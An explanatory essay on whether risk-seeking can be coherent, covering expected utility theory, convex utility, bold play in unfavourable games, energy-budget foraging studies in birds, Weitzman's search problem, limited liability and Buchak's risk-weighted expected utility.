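# Can risk-seeking be coherent by an agent's own values?

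## Gambles, utility and what coherence asks of an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that can deliberate and act, should choose given its beliefs and values. Much of it concerns gambles, which are options whose outcome depends on chance or on a fact the agent does not know. Buying a house and leaving an umbrella at home are both gambles in this sense. An agent is risk-seeking when it prefers a gamble to a sure thing worth at least as much as the gamble's average outcome.

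An agent is coherent when its preferences and choices fit together and do not defeat its own values. Whether a risk-seeking preference can be coherent depends on why the agent has it. The agent may value a big win out of proportion to its size, give the better outcomes more weight than their probability, enjoy gambling, or care about chances for their own sake. Decision theorists mostly do not evaluate the agent's aims when they judge such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate and its beliefs reasonable.

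### One choice, three attitudes

Suppose an agent can choose between $50 for sure and a fair coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, weighted by probability, which here is ½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $50. The two options have the same expected value and differ only in risk. An agent who prefers the sure $50 is risk-averse, one who is indifferent is risk-neutral, and one who prefers the flip is risk-seeking. An agent who would still prefer the flip if the sure amount rose to $60 is more strongly risk-seeking.

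These labels always describe an attitude toward a particular good. A person who happily flips a coin for dollars may be very careful with years of life. The attitude may also hold only over a range, so the same person may flip for $100 but refuse to flip for $100,000.

The coin flip is a simple case of what economists call a mean-preserving spread. Replacing a sure $50 with an even chance of $40 or $60, and then of $0 or $100, moves the outcomes apart while keeping the average at $50. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing risk*, used such spreads, which shift probability from the middle of a distribution toward its tails, to define when one gamble is riskier than another. Their definition suggests a more demanding notion of risk-seeking, under which an agent welcomes every mean-preserving spread rather than just preferring gambles to certainty. Someone bored by certainty might meet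 only the weaker notion, preferring the $40-or-$60 flip to a sure $50 without wanting the outcomes pushed further apart. But the two notions coincide for agents who follow expected utility theory, as Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*.

### From expected value to expected utility

The oldest rule for choosing among gambles is to take the one with the highest expected value. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes when a game ends early. Under that rule, everyone must be risk-neutral about money and find the coin flip exactly as good as the $50.

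Nicolas Bernoulli soon raised a problem for the rule. He described a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼, $4 with probability ⅛, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 50 cents to the expected value, so the total is infinite and a follower of the rule should pay any finite price to play, but almost nobody would. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each answered that an agent should average the satisfaction that money brings, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that satisfaction grows as the logarithm of total wealth. Each extra dollar then adds less satisfaction than the one before, so his proposal requires an agent to be risk-averse in money at every level of wealth, whereas the earlier rule required risk neutrality.

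Modern expected utility theory keeps the averaging and lets each agent have its own curve. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. If a gamble yields outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and a rational agent, on this theory, prefers the option for which that sum is highest.

An agent could judge a gamble by its worst or best case, so the rule of averaging needs a justification. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from four axioms, which are conditions on preferences alone. The first, completeness, requires that the agent prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. The second, transitivity, means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The third, continuity, means that if B lies between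 A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Some people object to continuity because they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill.

The fourth is the independence axiom, and most of the argument about risk depends on it. Suppose the agent finds gamble B at least as good as gamble A. Then for any third gamble C and any probability p above zero, it must find "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C". If it strictly prefers B to A, it must also strictly prefer the mixture with B. For example, suppose an agent prefers the coin flip to $50, and each option is then placed behind a door that opens one time in five. The agent gets nothing if the door stays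 shut, so the flip is now a 10% chance of $100 and the $50 is now a 20% chance of $50. By independence, the agent must prefer the 10% chance of $100. The reasoning is that a shut door leaves the agent with the same thing either way, so only what happens when the door opens should count.

Many people violate the independence axiom. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s, given here with the encyclopedia's figures, the chooser can have $2,400 for sure or a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the sure money. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing whichever option the chooser takes, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Independence rules out this switch because only the part common to both options has changed.

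One defence is redescription, which adds a further feature of the gamble to its outcomes. If "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing", then the common part was not the only thing that changed, and the preferences no longer violate the independence axiom. But without limits on what may go into an outcome, redescription can reconcile any preference with expected utility theory, which then excludes nothing. The other defence is to give up independence, as Buchak and others do by using a risk function to adjust the weight of outcomes.

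Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies the four axioms exactly when its preferences maximise the expectation of some utility function. They also showed how to find the utilities. If u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, then u($50) is the chance of winning $100, and otherwise nothing, at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure $50. If that chance is 25%, u($50) = 0.25. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but once they are chosen, the agent's preferences determine every other utility.

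### Why risk-seeking amounts to convex utility

An agent with that tipping point takes the coin flip, because the flip has an expected utility of 0.5 and the sure $50 has a utility of 0.25. For this agent, the second $50 adds three times as much utility as the first. A utility curve that steepens in this way is convex, and under expected utility theory an agent is risk-seeking exactly when its utility curve is convex.

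With two outcomes this is almost a matter of reading the definition. A function u is convex when, for any amounts x and y and any probability p,

u(px + (1 − p)y) ≤ p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

The left side is the utility of getting the gamble's expected value for sure, and the right side is the gamble's expected utility. So the curve is convex exactly when the agent finds every two-outcome gamble at least as good as its expected value.

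Jensen's inequality extends the result to gambles with any number of outcomes. Let X be the amount that a gamble yields and m its expected value. At the point m one can draw a straight line that touches the convex curve and never rises above it. If its slope is k, then for every possible outcome x,

u(x) ≥ u(m) + k(x − m).

We can now average both sides over the outcomes, weighting each by its probability. The last term vanishes because the average of x is m, which leaves E[u(X)] ≥ u(m), where E is the probability-weighted average. The gamble therefore has at least as much expected utility as receiving its expected value for certain, and strictly more if the curve is strictly convex and the outcome is uncertain. If the curve is concave, meaning it flattens as it rises, the inequality reverses and the agent is risk-averse. If it is a straight line, the two sides are equal and the agent is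 risk-neutral.

The curve u(x) = (x/100)² fits the running example, since it assigns 0 to $0, 0.25 to $50 and 1 to $100. An agent with this curve would turn down a sure $70 for the coin flip. It would be indifferent between the flip and a sure amount of about $70.71, which has a utility of 0.5.

Measured in utility instead of dollars, the flip is an even chance of 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5, and $70.71 is 0.5 for certain, so the agent is indifferent between them. It would still be indifferent if the possible utilities were ten times as far apart with the same average, because expected utility theory ranks options only by average utility. An expected utility maximiser is therefore always risk-neutral in its own utility, however risk-seeking it is in money. On this theory, the claim that a rational agent is risk-neutral is true of utility but false of money, books, lives saved or anything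 else that can be counted without knowing what the agent prefers.

An agent can be risk-seeking about value itself only if it follows some rule other than maximising expected utility. Each outcome must also have an amount of value that doesn't depend on the agent's preferences between gambles. Philosophers disagree about whether outcomes have value in this sense.

### What utility measures

On a realist view, utility measures something that exists before any choice among gambles, such as the strength of a desire or the amount of satisfaction an outcome brings. Preferences are evidence of it, but they can be misleading. On a constructivist view, the agent's preferences come first and utility is defined from them. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, describes a parallel dispute about degrees of belief. Constructivists hold that the preferences explain the numbers,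 while realists hold that the attitudes the numbers represent help to explain the preferences. Buchak adds that some positions don't fit neatly into either camp, since a functionalist can hold that utility is a real psychological state and that its role in producing preferences is part of what makes it that state.

The phrase "by the agent's own values" means different things to constructivists and realists. Suppose Ana wants $50 exactly half as much as she wants $100, as far as she can tell from introspection and calm comparisons of sure outcomes. Her choices among gambles nonetheless satisfy all four axioms with u($50) = 0.25, and she takes the coin flip over $60. For a constructivist, her values are the pattern in her preferences, so the flip is the better option by her values. A realist sees a gap between the 0.25 derived from her gambles and the half that she feels. As Buchak observes,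 an agent can maximise the expectation of some utility function without maximising the expectation of its own.

The realist still has to decide whether the gap shows that Ana is making a mistake. Perhaps she is, because she ought to average what she really values and the average favours the $60. Or perhaps she isn't, because averaging is only one sensible way to work out a gamble's worth from the worth of its outcomes. The axioms cannot settle this, since Ana satisfies all of them.

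A story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson makes the realist's distinction hard to dismiss. In the dialogue that opens *Risk aversion as a problem of conjoint measurement* (1988), a gambler wants a new book, and a decision analyst offers him either one copy for sure or an even chance of three copies or none. He takes the one copy. The analyst calculates that the gamble would have given him one and a half copies on average and concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler replies that this is nonsense, because he is a risk-taker by temperament but a spare copy of a book is practically useless to him.

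*What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) gives a version in which the gambler already owns a copy he is fond of and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. If the first copy is worth 10 to him and spares are worth nothing, the swap averages 5, so he would refuse it even if he were risk-neutral. For a bookseller who can sell every copy for 10, the swap averages 15. If he also refuses, the reason may be that he dislikes risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method assigns both men a utility for one copy that is more than half the utility of three, so that number doesn't show whether a man refuses because he has no use for spares or because he dislikes risk.

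Risk-seeking choices likewise don't reveal the reasons behind them. Suppose two travellers each choose a coin flip for $100 or nothing over a sure $50. One does so because her ticket home costs $100 and half the fare is no use to her. The other values every dollar alike but gives more weight to the chance of the better outcome. Under expected utility theory, both choices imply convex utility for money between $0 and $100. If each traveller were given a ticket home and offered the flip again, only the second would still have his reason to gamble.

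Some economists reply that none of this matters, because utility only has to represent choices, and a single curve represents both men's choices, or both travellers'. *What is Risk Aversion?* argues that on this purely formal reading, we can no longer say that a person chose an option because it had the highest expected utility for her. We also can't use the theory to advise, since advice needs utilities that exist before the choice, or to describe how a rational agent reasons its way to a choice rather than just record the choices it has made. These are good objections to treating utility as mere bookkeeping, but they are weaker against the functionalist, for whom utility is real. The paper also concedes that complaints like Hansson's would be literally meaningless unless there is some way to measure utility without assumptions about attitudes to risk. The realist therefore needs a method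 of measurement, and several theories offer one, though they conflict.

### Four tests

Decision theorists sometimes describe coherence as consistency among preferences and sometimes as taking the means to one's ends. Buchak treats the two as connected, since inconsistent preferences can be a sign that an agent is not really pursuing its ends. The clearest example is an agent that prefers one option even though another is better for it whatever happens.

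Stochastic dominance extends that idea from particular events to probabilities. One gamble dominates another if, for every outcome level, it gives at least as great a chance of doing that well or better, and for some level a greater one. A bet that pays $110 on tails dominates a bet that pays $100 on heads, even though the second bet does better whenever the coin lands heads. Between the original flip and the sure $50 there is no dominance in either direction: the $50 gives a certainty of ending with at least $50, where the flip gives only an even chance, but the flip gives an even chance of ending with $100, where the sure thing gives none. Plain risk-seeking in money thus passes this test, and a case against it has to come from somewhere else. Four tests do most of the work:

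- Axioms: the agent's preferences satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, or there is a good reason to reject the condition they break.
- Stochastic dominance: the agent never prefers a gamble to one that dominates it.
- Description: the agent makes the same choice when the same options come in different words, for instance as losses instead of gains.
- Sequences: the agent does not defeat itself through a series of choices, as it would in a money pump, where trades that it accepts one by one leave it worse off for certain.

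## Thresholds, deadlines and later choices that make risk useful

The traveller who needs $100 for her ticket home has a convex utility curve because of the ticket's price, and a different price would change the curve. Many risk-seeking choices have similar causes. The agent accepts a lower expected value because the gamble might achieve an end that the sure thing cannot, because the agent can discard the bad outcomes, or because someone else bears them.

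### A sum that must be reached

Suppose the traveller has $50 and no use for money except to buy the ticket. Her utility is 0 below $100 and 1 at $100 or more. If someone offers her a 30% chance of $100 in exchange for her $50, she should accept. The gamble's expected value is only $30, but its expected utility is 0.3, and keeping the $50 has a utility of 0. She should even accept a 1% chance if nothing better is on offer.

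The 1% chance is attractive only because her money is otherwise useless. Suppose instead that she could spend the $50 on dinner and a room, and that the ticket is worth as much to her as $500 of such spending. A 30% chance of the ticket is worth 0.3 × $500 = $150 to her, which is more than the $50 she would give up, so she should still gamble. But she should refuse any chance below 10%. The price threshold still gives her a reason to take risks, but a weaker one when her money has other uses.

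Her deadline matters too. If she can earn $10 a day and the last train leaves in five days, she can save the rest of the fare and has no reason to gamble. If the train leaves in three days, she will have only $80 by then, and the 30% chance is again worth taking.

Even without time to save, she welcomes only some risks. Swapping her $50 for an even chance of $40 or $60 doesn't help, since neither amount covers the fare. She welcomes a mean-preserving spread that turns the $50 into an even chance of $0 or $100. But she rejects a further spread that turns the $100 into an even chance of $0 or $200, because it would cut her chance of getting home from one in two to one in four. Once she has the fare, she should refuse to exchange it even for a 90% chance of $1,000.

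These preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, but the case for them doesn't depend on that theory. Only two outcomes matter to her, getting home and not getting home, and an agent that respects stochastic dominance must choose the higher chance of the better one. Someone who gives extra weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones, would make the same choice. She is risk-seeking in dollars only because she values getting home, and taking the risk gives her some chance of that instead of none.

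### Bold play in an unfavourable game

Most gamblers with a target can make many bets instead of one. When the odds are unfavourable, small bets make the target much harder to reach, even though they may look prudent.

Suppose the traveller takes her $50 to a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, 18 of which win an even-money bet. If she stakes everything on one spin, she reaches $100 with probability 18/37, or 48.6%. If she bets $1 at a time until she has either $100 or nothing, her chance is about 6.3%.

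To derive the second figure, let P(k) be her chance of reaching $100 when she has k dollars, so that P(0) = 0 and P(100) = 1. Her next bet takes her to k + 1 dollars with probability 18/37 and to k − 1 dollars with probability 19/37. Therefore

P(k) = (18/37)P(k + 1) + (19/37)P(k − 1),

which rearranges to

P(k + 1) − P(k) = (19/18)[P(k) − P(k − 1)].

Each further dollar adds 19/18 times as much to her chance as the dollar before it. P is thus a convex curve, even though all she cares about is the target. If r stands for 19/18, the first 50 dollars' share of the total is

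P(50) = (r⁵⁰ − 1)/(r¹⁰⁰ − 1) = 1/(r⁵⁰ + 1).

Since r⁵⁰ is about 14.93, her chance is about 1/15.93, or 6.3%. The same method works for other fixed stakes if we count her money in units of the stake.

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching $100 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 48.6% | $50 |
| $25 | 47.3% | $100 |
| $10 | 43.3% | $249 |
| $5 | 36.8% | $488 |
| $1 | 6.3% | $1,618 |

The other columns follow from the last one. She loses an average of 1/37 of every dollar she stakes, or about 2.7 cents. A single $50 bet costs her $1.35 on average. With $1 bets she stakes the same money repeatedly, about $1,618 in total, and loses $43.72 on average. She always leaves with either $100 or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final money divided by $100.

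The single bet also stochastically dominates the series of $1 bets, because it gives a greater chance of $100 and otherwise the same result. Even a risk-averse gambler should prefer it. Only the decision to play at all needs the ticket as a justification, since she gives up a sure $50 for a gamble with an expected value of $48.65.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who tries to reach a target fortune through even-money bets, each with a less than one-half chance of winning. They proved that no other strategy gives a higher chance of success than bold play, in which the gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less (described in Schweinsberg 2018, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*).

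With $25, for example, a bold player must win twice in a row, which happens 23.7% of the time. With $75, she stakes only the $25 she needs to reach $100. If she loses, she still has $50 to try again, so her overall chance of success is 73.6%.

Small bets are better when the odds favour the player. Schweinsberg cites a result by Sheldon Ross that, in games played in whole units of money, always staking one unit is optimal if the chance of winning exceeds one half. If the traveller won 19 spins in 37 instead of 18, $1 bets would take her from $50 to $100 about 93.7% of the time, and a single bet only 51.4%, because each extra bet would work in her favour. A gambler who bets boldly when the odds are against her and timidly when they favour her is pursuing the same end in both games.

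Bold play remains optimal under several changes to the unfavourable game, including a target that grows with inflation and a reward that shrinks with each bet made before reaching the target. But a limit on stakes can make bold play a mistake. Suppose the target is $100, the limit is $30 and the player has $49. If she stakes $30 and loses, she has $19, and three wins in a row take her to $38, $68 and $98, which is $2 short. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20, and three wins take her to $40, $70 and $100. The smaller stake is better when wins are rare enough.

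David Heath, William Pruitt and William Sudderth found this kind of exception for games in which the chance of winning is very small. Schweinsberg extended it to every chance below one half, provided that the stake limit is an irrational fraction of the target. At some fortunes, a player in such a game does better to stake slightly less than the bold amount, which someone who simply loved large stakes would have no reason to do.

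### Animals that must last the night

Small birds in winter face a similar problem because they can't feed in the dark and must store enough energy by dusk to survive until morning. Suppose a bird needs 10 more units and can visit either a patch that always yields 8 or one that yields 4 or 12 with equal chance. Both average 8, but the bird will starve if it chooses the first patch and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the second. If it needs only 6 units, the first patch guarantees survival, while the second carries an even chance of starving.

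Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. An animal should seek risk when its average intake falls short of what it needs and avoid risk when its average intake exceeds it. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, describe the model behind the rule, which David Stephens published in 1981. The bird starts with reserves x₀ and gains energy at an average rate g over the remaining time s, so its expected reserves at dusk are m = x₀ + gs. It survives if its actual reserves exceed a critical level c. If reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its chance of survival is

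Φ((m − c)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. When m is less than c, the fraction is negative, and a larger σ moves it closer to zero and raises the chance of survival. When m is greater than c, a larger σ lowers it. A bird that expects to end the day 2 units short survives with probability 2.3% if σ is 1 and 30.9% if σ is 4. A bird that expects to have 2 units to spare survives with probability 97.7% and 69.1% respectively.

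Earlier in the day the bird still has time to make up a shortfall, so the value of energy doesn't jump at a single level. Houston and Rosenström show that the curve then has a smooth S shape, convex at low reserves and concave at high ones. The rule applies only near the threshold. If the bird needs 20 units, neither patch can save it, so it has no reason to prefer either. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a later version of the rule in which animals become indifferent to risk when their energy budget is very low or very high.

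The same article recounts the first experimental test, which Thomas Caraco and colleagues published in 1980. They inferred the utility curves of yellow-eyed juncos, which are small sparrows, from the birds' choices between seed rewards. The curves were concave when the birds had plenty of energy and convex when they were short of it.

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested a related species in more detail. He kept four birds in separate aviaries at 10°C with ten hours of light a day, and measured that a bird needed about 765 millet seeds a day to maintain its weight. The birds ate about 163 of these in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 for the rest of the day. He then withheld food for a time before starting to feed them at a controlled rate:

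- On a positive budget, a bird went one hour without food and then received 120 seeds an hour, or 900 by the end of the day.
- On a negative budget, it went four hours without food and then received 60 seeds an hour, or 270 in all.
- On a roughly balanced budget, it went two hours without food and then received 90 seeds an hour, or 585 in all.

In each experiment, one feeding station always offered the same number of seeds. The other offered one of two numbers with equal probability and had the same average as the first, such as 0 or 4 seeds against a constant 2. The bird first made 24 forced visits, 12 to each station, to learn what they offered, and then made 25 free choices. Caraco counted a preference only if the bird chose the same station at least 18 times.

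| Energy budget | Experiments | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

These results fit the rule well, but the 84 experiments used only four birds, with three birds tested at each budget. Caraco also relayed a reviewer's objection that a bird living in a permanently poor environment might cut its energy needs and continue to avoid risk.

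Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, identified a flaw in the design. To keep each bird on its intended budget, the experimenters made the wait after a reward proportional to its size, so the variable station varied the delay before food as well as the amount. The longer wait after a large reward also cancelled most of the reward's benefit, so choosing the variable station could hardly have made up a bird's deficit. The juncos may have been following a tendency that helps birds survive in the wild, but it did not help them survive in the aviary.

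A later experiment avoided the problem by changing the temperature, which alters how much energy a bird needs without altering its food. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between four seeds every time and an even chance of one or seven. They preferred the variable option at 1°C and the constant one at 19°C.

The evidence from other species is weaker. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies, of which 19 changed the animals' energy budgets while varying the amount of food. In 14 of these, the animals moved toward risk-seeking as their budgets fell, but only eight studies found a complete switch from avoiding risk to seeking it. The reviewers suspected that the true failure rate was higher, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. When the delay before food varied instead of the amount, animals almost always preferred the variable option, and changing their budgets made no convincing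 difference.

In 2013, Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies of variable amounts. Houston and Rosenström, who report that count, conclude that the data do not match the rule. They also note that monkeys and people often abandon a variable option after a bad outcome. Under the rule they never should, because a loss leaves them even further behind. The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* avoided risk when food patches were close together and were indifferent to it when the patches were far apart. They shifted in the direction the rule suggests but did not become risk-seeking.

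An animal may also have more than one threshold. Suppose it needs 6 units of food to survive and 10 to survive and breed. Survival alone is worth 5 to it, survival with breeding is worth 7, and death is worth 0. Three patches average 8 units each. The first always gives 8, which is worth 5. The second gives 6 or 10 with equal chance, which is worth (5 + 7)/2 = 6. The third gives 2 or 14 with equal chance, which is worth (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5. The best choice is the second patch, with moderate variation, because it offers a chance of breeding without a risk of starving. Houston and Rosenström note that a model of this kind can explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an option with intermediate variance in one experiment.

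Breeding can also have an uncertain deadline. An animal that may soon die from predators or disease gains less from building up its reserves slowly. In a model by John McNamara and colleagues, taking risks with food can then be best even when average intake is positive, especially once reserves are close to the level that breeding requires. By contrast, an animal that must survive many winter days still benefits from energy beyond what it needs tonight, because it can carry some reserves over to the next morning.

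In these models, an animal far from its goal does not always have a reason to gamble. Houston and Rosenström reject a popular version of the theory that says it always does. A bird that is hungry in the morning may still have time to reach its target by feeding steadily, just as the traveller could save her fare if she had five days.

The models rank choices by reproductive value, roughly an animal's expected contribution to future generations. This gives outcomes a value that doesn't depend on the animal's choices among gambles, which a realist about utility needs. But that value may differ from what the animal itself wants. A bird could maximise some utility without maximising reproductive value, so Houston and Rosenström distinguish the two. The energy-budget rule shows when seeking risk would help a bird survive, even if most animals don't follow the rule. It isn't evidence that a bird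 values risk for its own sake, because under the same rule the bird should avoid risk as soon as it has enough food within reach.

### Being able to choose later

An agent without a threshold can still benefit from a wide spread of outcomes if it can see the result before deciding whether to keep it. Suppose someone has 50 in reserve and can open one of two boxes for free. The first box holds 0 or 90 and the second holds 40 or 50, with equal chance in each case, so both average 45. After looking inside, she may keep either the contents or her reserve.

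If she opens the first box and finds 90, she takes it, and if she finds nothing, she keeps her 50. The first box is therefore worth (50 + 90)/2 = 70 to her. The second box never holds more than 50, so she ends up with 50 whatever she finds. If she had to choose before looking, she should refuse both boxes, since each averages less than 50.

In general, if X is the amount in the box and R is the reserve, she receives whichever is larger:

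max(X, R) = R + max(X − R, 0).

This function of X is flat up to R and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex. By Jensen's inequality, spreading out the contents of a box without changing their average cannot make the opportunity worse for someone who values each unit equally. It makes the opportunity better only if the spread puts outcomes on both sides of the reserve. A box holding 60 or 80 is worth no more to her than one holding a sure 70, because she would keep the contents in every case.

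The searcher's options include what she will do after looking, so she is choosing between a sure 50 and an even chance of 50 or 90. The second stochastically dominates the first, so both a risk-neutral agent and a very cautious one would open the box. She looks risk-seeking if one compares the box's average of 45 with her sure 50 and ignores her later choice.

If opening a box costs something, she could end up worse off than if she had left it closed. At a cost of 5, the first box leaves her with 45 or 85, an average of 65. A risk-neutral agent would still open it, but a sufficiently risk-averse agent might not. At a cost above 20, a risk-neutral agent would refuse too, because opening the box improves on her reserve by only 20 on average.

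In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved the problem of how to search through many boxes of this kind. The searcher knows the chances for each box, pays to open them one at a time and may stop whenever she likes and keep the best prize found so far. If one leaves aside the cost of delay, which Weitzman also allowed for, each box has a reservation value z that satisfies

opening cost = E[max(X − z, 0)].

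A box's reservation value is the value of the prize already in hand at which the searcher would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. She should open the box with the highest reservation value first, and stop once her best prize is at least as good as the reservation value of every unopened box.

If opening a box costs 5, the box with 0 or 90 has a reservation value of 80, because ½ × (90 − 80) = 5. The box with 40 or 50 has a reservation value of 40. Someone who already has 50 to fall back on should therefore open the first box and ignore the second.

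The rule can even put a box with a lower average first. Suppose a third box certainly holds 60 and also costs 5 to open. Its reservation value is 55, so the searcher should start with the box that holds 0 or 90. Half the time she finds 90 and stops. Otherwise she pays another 5 and takes the 60. Her average gain is

½ × 90 + ½ × (60 − 5) − 5 = 67.5.

If she opened the sure box first and then the variable one, she would average only 65, because she would always pay for both. Starting with the variable box is better because a good result there saves her the cost of opening the other. Weitzman's searcher is risk-neutral, valuing every unit of prize equally. She seeks variation only while she can still act on what she learns. If she had to accept whatever the next box contained, she would choose the box with the highest average prize after costs.

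### When someone else bears the loss

In the box problem, the searcher's own reserve protects her from bad outcomes. Sometimes other people provide that protection. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they invested, but they don't have to repay the company's debts themselves.

Suppose a company owes a lender 100 and its owner must choose between two projects. The safe one brings in 105 for certain. The risky one brings in 60 or 140 with equal chance, for an average of 100. The owner receives whatever is left after the debt, so the safe project gives her 5 and the risky one gives her 40 or nothing, an average of 20. The lender receives 100 from the safe project and an average of 80 from the risky one. On average, the risky project leaves the owner 15 better off than the safe one and the lender 20 worse off.

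The owner's payoff is max(X − 100, 0), where X is what the project brings in. This has the same convex shape as the searcher's gain from opening a box. But the owner benefits from risk because the lender absorbs the shortfall when the project fails, while the searcher imposes no loss on anyone. If the owner had to make up the shortfall herself, she would gain or lose 40 on the risky project, averaging zero, and would prefer the safe 5. Even with limited liability, a sufficiently risk-averse owner would choose the safe project, because the risky one leaves her with nothing half the time.

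For an owner who cares only about her own money and values each unit equally, the risky project is a coherent choice. The lender has good reason to forbid it or charge more for the loan, but doing so would not show that the owner's preferences conflict with one another. If she cares as much about the lender's money as about her own, the safe project is worth 105 to her and the risky one 100, so choosing the risky project because it gives her a larger share would go against her own values.

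## Giving extra weight to the best outcomes

The second traveller values every dollar equally but gives the better outcome of the coin flip more weight than its probability. He has no deadline to meet, no further choice to make after the coin lands and nobody to absorb his losses. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes agents like him by adding a third attitude to the utilities and probabilities of expected utility theory.

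### From probabilities to weights

Take a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, and let p be the chance of the better one. The agent is sure of doing at least as well as x₁ and has a chance p of improving on it, so the expected utility is

EU = u(x₁) + p[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

Buchak keeps this form but replaces p with r(p). The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

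The risk function r turns a probability p into a weight r(p) between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The weight never falls as p rises.

Suppose the second traveller has u(x) = x and r(p) = √p. He then gives the better outcome of a fair coin flip a weight of about 0.707, so he values the flip at 0.707 × $100 = $70.70 and would take it over a sure $70. A more cautious agent with r(p) = p² would give the same outcome a weight of 0.25 and value the flip at $25. If r(p) = p, the flip is worth $50 and the formula reduces to expected utility.

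The table gives the sure amount that each agent would find as good as each of four gambles, assuming that utility is linear and each gamble yields either a prize or nothing.

| Risk function | Shape | 50% chance of $100 | 1% chance of $100 | 99% chance of $100 | One-in-a-million chance of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p² | convex | $25 | $0.01 | $98.01 | a tiny fraction of a cent |
| p | linear | $50 | $1 | $99 | $1 |
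| 2p − p² | concave | $75 | $1.99 | $99.99 | $2 |
| √p | concave | $70.71 | $10 | $99.50 | $1,000 |

With a convex risk function, the last few percentage points of probability add the most value. The first agent would pay $1.99 to raise the chance of winning $100 from 99% to 100%, but only one cent to raise it from zero to 1%. With a concave function, the first few points add the most value, and the agent is risk-inclined.

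Risk-inclined agents can differ greatly. The agent with 2p − p² likes even chances more than the second traveller does, but would pay only $2 for the one-in-a-million gamble, for which the traveller would pay $1,000. Since 2p − p² is the probability of at least one win in two independent tries, this agent values every gamble at what it would be worth on average if he could play twice and keep the better result. But he knows that he gets only one draw, unlike the searcher with her boxes, who could sometimes keep the better of two results.

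For more than two outcomes, rank them from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

In an example of Buchak's, a gamble pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The agent is sure of $1, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of another $2. The second traveller values the gamble at 1 + √½ × 1 + √¼ × 2, or about $2.71, although its expected value is $2. He gives the $4 outcome a weight of 0.5 and the $2 outcome a weight of about 0.207, even though they are equally probable.

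The formula applies r to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, because weighting each outcome's probability separately leads to absurd choices. Suppose someone multiplied each outcome by the square root of its own probability. He would value an even chance of $99 or $100 at 0.707 × 99 + 0.707 × 100, or about $140.70, and would prefer it to a sure $100. With Buchak's formula, the second traveller values the gamble at $99.71.

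The economist John Quiggin solved this problem in 1982 with a theory he called anticipated utility. Economists now call such theories rank-dependent, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Buchak's theory is formally identical to Quiggin's, but that she offers it as an account of rational choice and he offered his as a description of behaviour. Quiggin also took the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak uses the agent's own degrees of belief.

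If r is strictly increasing, the agent never prefers a gamble to one that stochastically dominates it, so the second traveller passes that test of coherence. An agent who looks only at the best possible outcome does not fully pass, because his risk function is 1 for every probability above zero. He is therefore indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of $100. Easwaran shows that if weights can be infinite, an agent can put the best outcome ahead of all others and still respect stochastic dominance.

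### Same price, different reasons

The first section's agent with utility (x/100)² also valued the coin flip at $70.71. He and the second traveller agree about every gamble that pays either a single prize or nothing, because each values a chance p of $X at √p × $X. Someone who saw only choices between such gambles could not tell convex utility from a concave risk function.

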